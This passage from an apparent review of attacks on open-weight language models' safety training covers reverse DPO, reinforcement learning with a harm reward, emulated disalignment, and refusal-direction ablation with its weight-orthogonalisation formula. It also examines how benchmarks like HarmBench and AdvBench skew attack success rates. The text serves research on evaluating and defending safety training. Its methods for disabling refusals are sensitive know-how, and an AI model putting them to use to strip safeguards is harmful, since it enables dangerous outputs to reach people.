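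ReFT and embedding attacks both leave the weights frozen. ReFT learns a function that computes a correction from each activation it receives, and it can apply that function deep inside the model. An embedding attack instead learns fixed vectors at the input, which the unmodified layers then process. Developers can also use trained input vectors harmlessly, by placing them in front of a prompt to adapt a model to a task. Wu and colleagues note that this often performs far worse than other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods and slows the model down. Their comparison concerns ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show that the attack is weak.

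ASR also measures different things for different attacks. A trained ReFT correction can be tested on harmful prompts that were not in its training data, and its ASR then measures a general loss of refusal. An attacker may instead optimise new embeddings for each harmful prompt. ASR then measures how many prompts succeed when attacked individually, and the compute required grows with every prompt. Utility is also harder to define if the altered vectors are present only when the attacker asks something harmful. The model's score on an ordinary exam is then just the original score, which doesn't show whether the harmful answers are any good. Running the exam with the altered vectors in place would be more informative, as would grading the quality of the harmful answers directly.

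### Why a reference model tends to preserve utility

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely, and nothing in its loss refers to the original model. Training against a reference adds that comparison. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective as

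$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ for answers $y$ that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes to prompts $x$ from a set $D$. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the model often produces answers that the reference would almost never give.

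This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best model is the reference with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If every answer to a prompt has the same reward, the scaling cancels out and the best model behaves exactly like the reference on that prompt. This is the main theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to preserve utility on tasks the reward doesn't affect, such as school mathematics questions.

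The penalty also limits the damage from a bad reward function. Suppose the original model answers a harmless question correctly 60% of the time, vaguely 39.9% of the time, and with gibberish 0.1% of the time. A faulty reward function gives the gibberish 1 and the other two answers 0. With $\beta = 1$, the solution raises the probability of gibberish to only 0.27%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 95.7%. Rafailov and colleagues similarly explain that the penalty keeps the model near text on which the reward function is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

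The guarantee is weaker in practice than the formula suggests. The solution treats each prompt separately, but a real model answers all prompts with the same weights, so an update that helps with one prompt can disturb others. Training also computes the penalty only on the prompts in $D$. If these are all harmful requests, nothing directly protects the model's mathematical ability. One remedy is to compare the model with its reference on harmless text, as defenders do in TAR, a method for making models resist tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes part of TAR's loss as the squared distance between the trained model's activations on harmless text and those of the original model.

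The reference copy of Llama 3 Instruct also refuses, which makes the attack harder because the penalty applies to losing refusals as well as to losing grammar. A strong penalty may keep the model capable but leave many refusals in place, while a weak one may let training remove the refusals but also damage the model. A result at one value of $\beta$ is one point on that trade-off, and it means little unless the paper reports $\beta$ and measures utility.

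### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function and a steady supply of new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Meta used in Llama 3's safety training, avoids both. It starts from the solution above and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

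Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it drops out of the difference, which is convenient because it would be very expensive to compute. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

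The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss for each pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the difference between the logarithms is $\log 4$. With $\beta = 1$, $\sigma$ is then 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, the relative odds of the two answers would have to shift by a factor of about a million to reach the same loss. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move much further from the reference before the loss levels off.

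The DPO loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, but an implicit constraint can be loose, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If the preferred answer falls to half its original probability and the other falls to an eighth, the difference is again $\log 4$ and the loss is again 0.22, although both answers have become less likely and other text must have become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder objective, which lacked DPO's weighting of examples by how wrongly the model ranks them, could make a model degenerate. DPO handles this better, but the fact that a model was trained with DPO still isn't evidence that it kept its utility.

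### Reversed preferences

The DPO loss does not require the preferred answer to be the safe one. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) uses DPO to make Llama 3.1 and other models safer, but swapping the two labels in each pair turns the same procedure into an attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) formalises a limited version, in which an attacker may swap the labels on at most $K$ of $N$ pairs and a defender then trains on the data without knowing which pairs were changed. An attacker who has downloaded the weights does the training, so $K$ can equal $N$ and there is no defender.

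Yi and colleagues proposed this attack, called reverse DPO, in 2024. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, and then repeated it while freezing a group of layers that the paper identifies as important for safety. The figures are the share of answers that counted as harmful.

| Model | Reverse DPO | Reverse DPO, safety layers frozen |
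|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.6% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Phi-3 mini | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 12.1% |

In this direct test on Llama 3, the attack made the model give harmful answers to a substantial share of the prompts. Only the middle column describes the threat to an open-weight model, since an attacker has no reason to freeze the layers. The rate of harmful answers is well below the 80% that Qi, Zeng and colleagues reached on Llama 2 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the two studies are not directly comparable. The researchers also ran the experiment to support a defence, so they had little reason to look for the strongest version of the attack. The comparison is between two attacked models, so on its own it can't show how much ability Llama 3 kept.

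*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that DPO on a small set of innocuous preference pairs weakened refusals in both closed and open-weight models, so inspecting preference data may not reveal that it is harmful.

The mathematics of DPO also leads to a method that requires no training. DPO treats the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference as a reward. The log-ratio between a safety-trained model and its pretrained version therefore acts as a safety reward, which anyone who can run both models can compute. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, combine the two models' token probabilities to push in the opposite direction from safety training. They prove that this emulates fine-tuning a model to minimise the safety reward. In their tests on Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral and Alpaca models, the method doubled the harmfulness of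 the pretrained models.

Zhou and colleagues did not test Llama 3, but the method could be tried on most Llama 3 models because Meta published versions from before and after safety training. Strictly speaking, the method isn't tampering, because it leaves the weights and activations of both models unchanged. It is still a problem for safety training because it relies on the difference that the training made, and Zhou and colleagues argue that stronger safety training gives it more to reverse.

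### Reinforcement learning as an attack

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers and DPO needs pairs of them. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score what the model writes. A common current method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares each score with the group's average. *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives the comparison as

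$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ in a group of $G$. If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation about 3.5. The last answer then gets +1.7 and the others −0.6 each, so training makes the last one more likely. If all four score 0, no answer is better than average and there is nothing to reinforce.

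GRPO can be run with or without a reference model. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas older methods put it in the reward. *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* follows other recent work in omitting the penalty. Readers therefore can't tell from the algorithm's name whether anything kept the model near its original behaviour.

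Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, tested GRPO as an attack on three models, including one that the paper calls LLaMA3-8B. (It cites Meta's paper on the 3.1 generation, so the exact release is uncertain.) A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for harmfulness and technical detail, and those scores served as the reward. The test covered two areas, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. These are the average harm scores during the attack:

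| Training steps | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

Llama 3 barely changed in the first 20 steps, but its safety training had failed almost completely by step 50. This fits how GRPO works, because when a model nearly always refuses, there is little to reinforce until a few of its answers begin to differ. Cao writes in summary that models collapse within 50 steps, which is true of Llama 3 and Ministral but not of Qwen, whose score was still only 2.5 at step 50.

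The evidence that reinforcement learning can stop Llama 3 from refusing is fairly convincing, but it is much less clear whether the resulting model is useful to an attacker. Cao used the same criteria to train the model and to measure success, so the final scores may partly reflect answers that suit the scoring model. Cao also ran no test of general ability. One example in the paper, from an attacked model after 185 steps, repeats the word "highly" many times and contains no usable instructions, yet Cao presents it as an example of increasingly detailed harmful content. The paper's update rule has no penalty term based on a reference model, and the listed training settings don't mention one. If training had no such penalty, that could explain the gibberish, although other causes are possible.

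The same problem affects Cao's proposed defence, which trains models to give short, uniform refusals so that an attacker's reward function has no differences to reinforce. Under attack, the defended Llama 3 never had a harm score above 2.0. But the sample answer from a defended model reads "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved", which is not a refusal, so a low harm score could mean that the model is broken rather than safe.

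Cao also argues that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than supervised fine-tuning, partly because supervised attacks need thousands of examples. But Cao's experiments include no supervised attack, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues had a large effect on Llama 2 with only ten examples. A fair test would use the same model, prompts, judge and utility limit for both methods, with a judge that played no part in the training. The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues provides most of this setup, but its nine attacks include neither DPO nor reinforcement learning. Its worst-case scores for Llama 3 could therefore be too low if either method is stronger than the attacks it tested.

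## Removing the refusal direction

The attacks described so far all train the model's weights, an adapter or a correction to the activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) stopped 13 chat models from refusing without training anything. For each model, they found one direction in activation space and removed it. This required harmful questions, but no gradients or harmful answers. Later researchers have disputed the paper's claim that a single direction mediates refusal more than they have disputed the practical result.

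### From two averages to one direction

Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, run the model on each, and record its activation after it has read the request but before it starts to answer. Average the activations for each set and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The vector $r$ points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In a two-dimensional toy model, suppose two harmful prompts give the activations $(5,\ 4)$ and $(3,\ 6)$, and two harmless ones give $(0,\ 2)$ and $(2,\ 0)$. The averages are $(4,\ 5)$ and $(1,\ 1)$, so $r = (3,\ 4)$. Its length is 5, so $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$.

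Prompts differ in topic, length and wording, but most of these differences cancel out if both sets are similarly varied. The difference between the averages then reflects the systematic differences between the sets. These should include the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal, but they can also include incidental differences. If the harmful prompts were mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, $r$ would partly encode the difference between commands and questions.

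Directional ablation removes the component of an activation $h$ along $\hat r$:

$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^{\top} h$$

For $h = (2,\ 1)$, the component is $\hat r^{\top} h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so

$$h' = (2,\ 1) - 2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

The result has no component along $\hat r$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, while its component in the perpendicular direction is still 1. The formula doesn't change an activation that has no component along $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues apply it throughout the model, because otherwise a later layer could write the direction back into the residual stream.

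### What the two causal tests establish

A difference between averages shows only a correlation, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour. They first removed it while the models answered 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The models came from five families, had up to 72 billion parameters, and included Llama 3 8B and 70B. The unmodified models refused nearly all the prompts, but removing the direction lowered their refusal rates and led them to produce unsafe answers. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a rate is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to establish an effect of this size but too large to separate models with similar rates.

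In the second test, the researchers instead added $r$ to the activations while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Neither test alone is enough to show that the direction controls refusal. A model may stop refusing after ablation because it is damaged. For example, a model that produces gibberish no longer refuses anything. Adding the direction helps to rule this out because it produces fluent refusals, which general damage would not do. But adding a large multiple of the direction might make the model refuse through a mechanism it never normally uses. Ablation shows that the direction also matters in ordinary refusals.

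Even together, the tests don't show that the direction is the only one that causes refusal. For example, a model could add up three signals and refuse when the total exceeds 5. If a harmful prompt produces 2 on each signal, the total is 6, and removing any one signal lowers it to 4, so the model answers. If a harmless prompt produces 0 on each, adding 6 to any one signal makes the model refuse. All three signals pass both tests, so an experimenter who found only one could easily conclude that refusal had a single cause.

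The refusal direction also helps explain some prompt attacks. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with and without an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an automated search found to get past refusals. The suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction almost to the level of harmless prompts, but random suffixes of the same length did not. With the adversarial suffix, the parts of the model that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This analysis covers one suffix and one small model. If the result holds more widely, some prompt attacks weaken the same signal as ablation, so the effects of the two may not simply add up.

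### Writing the change into the weights

Ablating activations requires extra code that runs alongside the model. An attacker can get the same result by editing the weights once. The reason is that layers only ever add to the residual stream. Suppose the stream holds $h$, and a layer adds $Wt$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $t$ is the matrix's input. Removing $\hat r$ from the sum gives

$$(h + Wt) - \hat r \hat r^{\top}(h + Wt) = (h - \hat r \hat r^{\top} h) + (W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W)\,t$$

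If earlier steps have already removed $\hat r$ from $h$, the first bracket is just $h$. The rest is what the layer would have added if its matrix had been

$$W' = W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W$$

If this edit is applied to the embedding matrix and every other matrix that writes to the residual stream, no layer can write along $\hat r$, so there is no component in that direction to remove at run time.

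In the toy model, let the columns of $W$ be $(2,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ -2)$. Removing $\hat r$ from each gives the columns of $W'$, $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ and $(1.6,\ -1.2)$. For the input $t = (1,\ 1)$, the original matrix produces $(3,\ -1)$, and ablating this output gives $(2.4,\ -1.8)$. The edited matrix produces the same vector directly.

Arditi and colleagues call this weight orthogonalization and shorten it to Ortho in their results tables. Practitioners usually call it abliteration. The change to each matrix, $-\hat r(\hat r^{\top} W)$, is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has the same form as a rank-one LoRA update. LoRA learns its vectors by training on example answers, whereas weight orthogonalization computes them from $\hat r$ and the existing weights.

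Ablating the refusal direction at run time is equivalent to orthogonalizing the weights against it, so a refusal rate measured for one also applies to the other. Run-time ablation leaves Meta's weight files unchanged, as ReFT does. Orthogonalization produces altered files that run without special software, and anyone can detect the change by comparing them with the originals.

The equivalence depends on the architecture. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that some models normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, which restores part of the removed direction. Normalisation typically multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. With factors of 2 and 1, $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ becomes $(1.6,\ -0.6)$, which has a component of 0.48 along $\hat r$. A weight edit may therefore fail on such a model for a reason unrelated to the model's safety training.

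Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. That is no lower than Volkov's estimate for fine-tuning Llama 3 70B, though the two figures come from different set-ups. The clearer advantage over fine-tuning is that the attacker doesn't have to collect or write harmful answers. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, the edit mostly preserved general ability.

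### How the prompt changes the result

The ASR after orthogonalization can depend heavily on the system prompt. Arditi and colleagues ran the edited Llama 2 and Qwen models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set, once with each model's default system prompt and once without it.

| Edited model | ASR with system prompt | ASR without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
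| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two figures correspond to 36 and 127 successes with the same weights. Llama 2's default prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only tells the model to be a helpful assistant. The researchers speculate that the edit removes a model's own tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow instructions, so the edited Llama 2 still avoids harmful content when told to. This explanation fits the contrast between the two families well.

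An attacker who has the weights can delete the system prompt, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for open-weight models. The other column alone could suggest that Llama 2 70B resists the attack. The choice of column also affects comparisons between attacks. With the system prompt in place, an attack that optimised a separate suffix for every request reached 34.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 22.6% for the edited model. The paper gives no figure for that attack without the prompt, so we can't compare the two under the conditions a real attacker would choose.

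The comparison also lacks a score for the unmodified Llama 2 7B without its system prompt. The model scored 0.0% with the prompt, so the rise to 79.9% reflects both the edit and the prompt's removal. Separating the two effects would require scores for the original and edited models, each with and without the prompt.

Refusal rates also depend on the chat template, the set of markers that software places around a user's request to show where it ends and where the answer begins. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave unmodified models harmful instructions from AdvBench and left out the markers that follow the request. The refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. An evaluator who accidentally left out those markers only when testing the tampered model could mistake a drop of that size for the effect of the attack.

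Multiple-choice questions can hide refusal almost entirely. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and asked each one both with lettered options and as an open question. Llama 3.1 8B refused a substantial share of the open questions but almost never refused the same ones in multiple-choice form, and it answered them correctly about as often as questions it would not have refused in open form. When the model was asked open questions that it usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction (0 means no alignment and 1 means the same direction). In multiple-choice form, the similarity fell to less than 0.04, close to the value for benign prompts.

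Removing the refusal direction hardly changed which answer letters the model chose. A multiple-choice test would therefore give about the same score before and after ablation, even if the model had stopped refusing entirely, so it can measure what a model knows but not whether tampering worked. Results for the study's second model, Qwen3 8B, were similar but much weaker.

### Why one direction might be enough

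Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that a model handles requests about topics as different as fraud, weapons and harassment with one shared direction because the refusals in its training data are worded repetitively. This explanation builds on the idea that safety training acts largely on the first tokens of an answer.

During training, the loss on the first token of a refusal produces a gradient at the model's last layer:

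$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i$$

Here $w_{r_i}$ is the output vector for the first token of the refusal in example $i$, and $W p_i$ is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with the same token, every gradient contains the same term $-w_r$. Unless $W p_i$ cancels this term, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in much the same direction.

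Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors makes substantial use of. For the first tokens of the refusals, it equals one divided by the share of the most common token. The stable rank is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ if 80 of 100 refusals open with "I", and 4 if the refusals are split evenly among four opening tokens. In the experiments, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks inside the model and weaker ablation attacks.

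The main evidence is a case study of one model, OLMo 2 1B (about a billion parameters), so it may not apply to Llama 3. It is consistent, though, with Arditi and colleagues listing "I cannot" as the only characteristic opening of Llama 3's refusals.

### Is there only one direction?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction suppresses most refusals in the models they tested. Their title suggests the stronger claim that refusal has only one direction. The example with three signals illustrates that removing one direction can suppress most refusals even when refusal has more than one.

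*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence against a unique refusal direction. The researchers used gradients, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that cause refusal when added and suppress it when removed. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, called concept cones. A cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. In two dimensions, the cone of $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$ contains $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ but not $(0.6,\ -0.8)$.

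They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, including Llama 3 8B. They checked each cone by ablating 256 randomly sampled directions from it, one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't mean there are five equally good refusal directions.

Several perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular directions, the activations in later layers also became less aligned with the other, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's presence in the activations unchanged throughout the model. Some directions passed this stricter test and still suppressed refusal much better than random ones, but each additional direction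 tended to work less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of them together worked better than removing the original difference-in-means direction.

This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one component, but weaker evidence that the components do different jobs, because the researchers trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, which they generated with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited the search. Either way, ablating their best single directions was only about as effective as ablating the difference-in-means direction, though it did less damage to the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

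In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked instead at different reasons for refusing. They computed separate directions for 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, requests with missing information and requests that a language model can't carry out. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but far from identical. Adding almost any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts until the model refused nearly everything. The refusals differed mainly in style, with directions from one category producing moral objections and those from another producing short expressions of confusion.

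Removing the directions gave less uniform results. On Llama 3 8B, removing directions from single categories turned between 14.1% and 39.1% of refusals in a mixed test set into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 69.5%. Geometry may explain part of this difference. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of the first also adds 5 units of the second, so adding enough of either has a large effect on both. But removing the first from an activation that lies along the second leaves 75% of the second in place. Related directions can therefore be nearly interchangeable for causing refusals but much less so for removing them.

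The low single-category figures are hard to reconcile with another finding in the paper, that removing a direction based on safety prompts sharply reduced safety-style refusals but left many other kinds. The mixed direction is also a single direction, so the study supports the practical finding but weakens the idea that one natural direction covers every refusal. It also shows that the prompts used to find a direction affect which refusals disappear. An evaluator should report the categories of those prompts and test on other categories too, since a low ASR may only mean that the direction came from too narrow a set.

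### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao and colleagues question what the refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues took it from activations at the template markers after the request, but Zhao's group also examined the last token of the request itself. At that token, activations for harmful requests that the model had accepted still resembled those for other harmful requests, whereas at the end of the template they resembled those for accepted harmless ones. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect mainly whether it is harmful, and those at the end of the template mainly whether the model will refuse it.

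The researchers computed a direction at each position and added it to harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. This measure alone does not clearly distinguish the two directions.

To separate the harmfulness and refusal directions, the team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, where the correct answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The main results are for Qwen2 7B, with similar results for the other models. They suggest that the refusal direction affects the decision to decline without changing the model's assessment of the request. Because "No" is also a typical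 way of refusing, the refusal direction might simply make negative words more likely, but it would still be distinct from a representation of harm.

Removing the refusal direction stops the model from refusing, but probably doesn't remove its representation of the request as harmful. The same seems to be true of fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful examples, the models began to accept harmful requests, but their representation of harmfulness barely changed. A monitor could in principle use that representation to detect harmful requests even in a tampered model, but an attacker running the model privately would have no reason to install one.

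### Does one direction still suffice?

The practical finding has held up less well on some newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. For Qwen3 8B, raising the ASR above 50% required removing at least three directions. This shows that one direction isn't always enough, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results, which concern older models. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Arditi and colleagues had succeeded with one direction on models as large as 72 billion parameters.

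Young compared older and newer releases from several model families and found that the newer ones were not consistently more resistant. The outcome depended on the pair of releases, the method, and the limit Young set on how far an edit could shift the model's predictions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result for Llama 3 applies to a later model, or that a model is safe from ablation because one version of the method failed on it. For Llama 3 8B, Young cites work describing one dominant direction that governs refusal and smaller perpendicular ones, such as one related to role-play, that adjust it. If that account is right, removing a single direction would still disable most of Llama 3's refusals, even though the model represents refusal in more than one dimension.

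## Choosing the harmful prompts

An attack's success rate depends as much on the test prompts as on the attack. Several results above come from public prompt sets. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish tested their fine-tuned Llama 2 on AdvBench, and Arditi and colleagues used JailbreakBench and HarmBench. These sets differ in difficulty, repetitiveness and definition of harm.

| Set | Harmful prompts | Categories | Origin |
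|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Broad themes | A language model wrote them |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 400 are text only | 7 | Researchers wrote them, guided by four companies' usage policies |
| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless counterparts | 10, with 10 prompts each | 55 new, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, 18 from AdvBench |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6, with at least 50 prompts each | 221 new, 92 filtered from seven earlier sources |

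### AdvBench and its repetitions

AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which reports 500 harmful instructions, though later studies count 520. The paper treats an attack as successful if the model makes any attempt to comply. AdvBench is still the easiest set for comparing new results with old ones because so many early papers used it.

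AdvBench's main fault is redundancy. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of its 520 prompts are about homemade explosives. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, removed prompts with the same meaning, partly by hand and partly by machine, which left 58 distinct behaviours.

Repetition makes a result look more precise than it is. If a tampered model complies with 80% of 520 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 percentage points either way. But if the model treats all versions of a request alike, there are effectively only 58 observations, and the interval grows to about 10 points either way. The five refusals that Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish counted on AdvBench could be responses to five different requests or to five wordings of the same request.

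Many of the prompts are also mild. One of the HarmBench researchers took 20 random AdvBench prompts, spent ten minutes searching online for each, and found the requested information for half of them. A model that answers such a prompt has stopped refusing, but it has given the user little information that was hard to find.

### The four parts of HarmBench

HarmBench contains 510 "behaviours", its term for the harmful things a prompt asks for. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write the behaviours themselves. They tried to leave out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. The behaviours fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm.

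The behaviours are also divided into four types, and this division matters more for evaluation. The 200 standard behaviours are short requests in the style of AdvBench. The 100 contextual behaviours include background text that the request refers to, such as details about a person the model is asked to deceive. The 100 copyright behaviours ask for the text of books or song lyrics. The remaining 110 multimodal behaviours include an image, so they can't be used on a text-only Llama 3.

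The contextual requests are the most useful part for judging severity. In the same search test, the researcher found answers to none of the 20 contextual behaviours sampled. With so small a sample, the true share could be as high as about 17%, but the contrast with AdvBench is still clear. Models also tend to refuse contextual requests less often. When Mazeika and colleagues put the requests to 29 models without a jailbreak, the average ASR was 23.9% on standard behaviours and 46.2% on contextual ones. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also singles out the contextual behaviours as particularly important.

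A test that uses only standard requests can miss large differences between models. Koala 7B and Mistral 7B, two small open-weight models, complied with similar shares of the standard requests (49.5% and 46.0%), but with 54% and 86% of the contextual requests.

### Why copyright needs its own score

For most of HarmBench, a trained classifier checks whether the model either produced the behaviour or clearly tried to. An attempt counts even if it contains mistakes, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness separately from ability. This rule doesn't work for copyright. If a model writes something that resembles a famous song, it is hard to tell whether the model tried to reproduce the lyrics and failed or wrote something original in the same style.

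Mazeika and colleagues therefore compare the text directly. They cut the protected work into overlapping chunks, compute a short fingerprint (a hash) for each, and check whether the model's answer contains chunks with matching or nearly matching fingerprints. A model counts as harmful only if it reproduces the text, so one that complies with the request but didn't memorise the text during pretraining scores zero.

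Averaging this score with the others can change a conclusion. These are the researchers' results for two sizes of unmodified Qwen chat model on direct requests, with the last row calculated from the standard and contextual rows:

| HarmBench requests | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (200) | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Contextual (100) | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Copyright (100) | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| All 400 text requests | 13.0% | 18.3% |
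| All except copyright | 16.0% | 15.7% |

The larger model scores as less safe overall only because it has a better memory. Without the copyright items, the two models are practically equal. In a comparison of Llama 3 8B and 70B, a higher overall ASR for the 70B might likewise be mistaken for weaker safety training.

Copyright items also limit the score a tampered model can reach. A model that complied with every standard and contextual request but had memorised none of the protected texts would score 75% on the 400 text requests. Zephyr 7B, whose developers did not train it to avoid harmful answers, scored about 66% overall but 84% without the copyright items. A reader who saw only the 66% might conclude that the model refused a third of the requests. The scoring method may also help explain Volkov's observation that all known attacks do poorly on copyright prompts.

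Copyright results are still worth reporting, but separately and under a name such as "verbatim reproduction". A drop after tampering might mean that the attack damaged the model's memory.

### JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and BeaverTails

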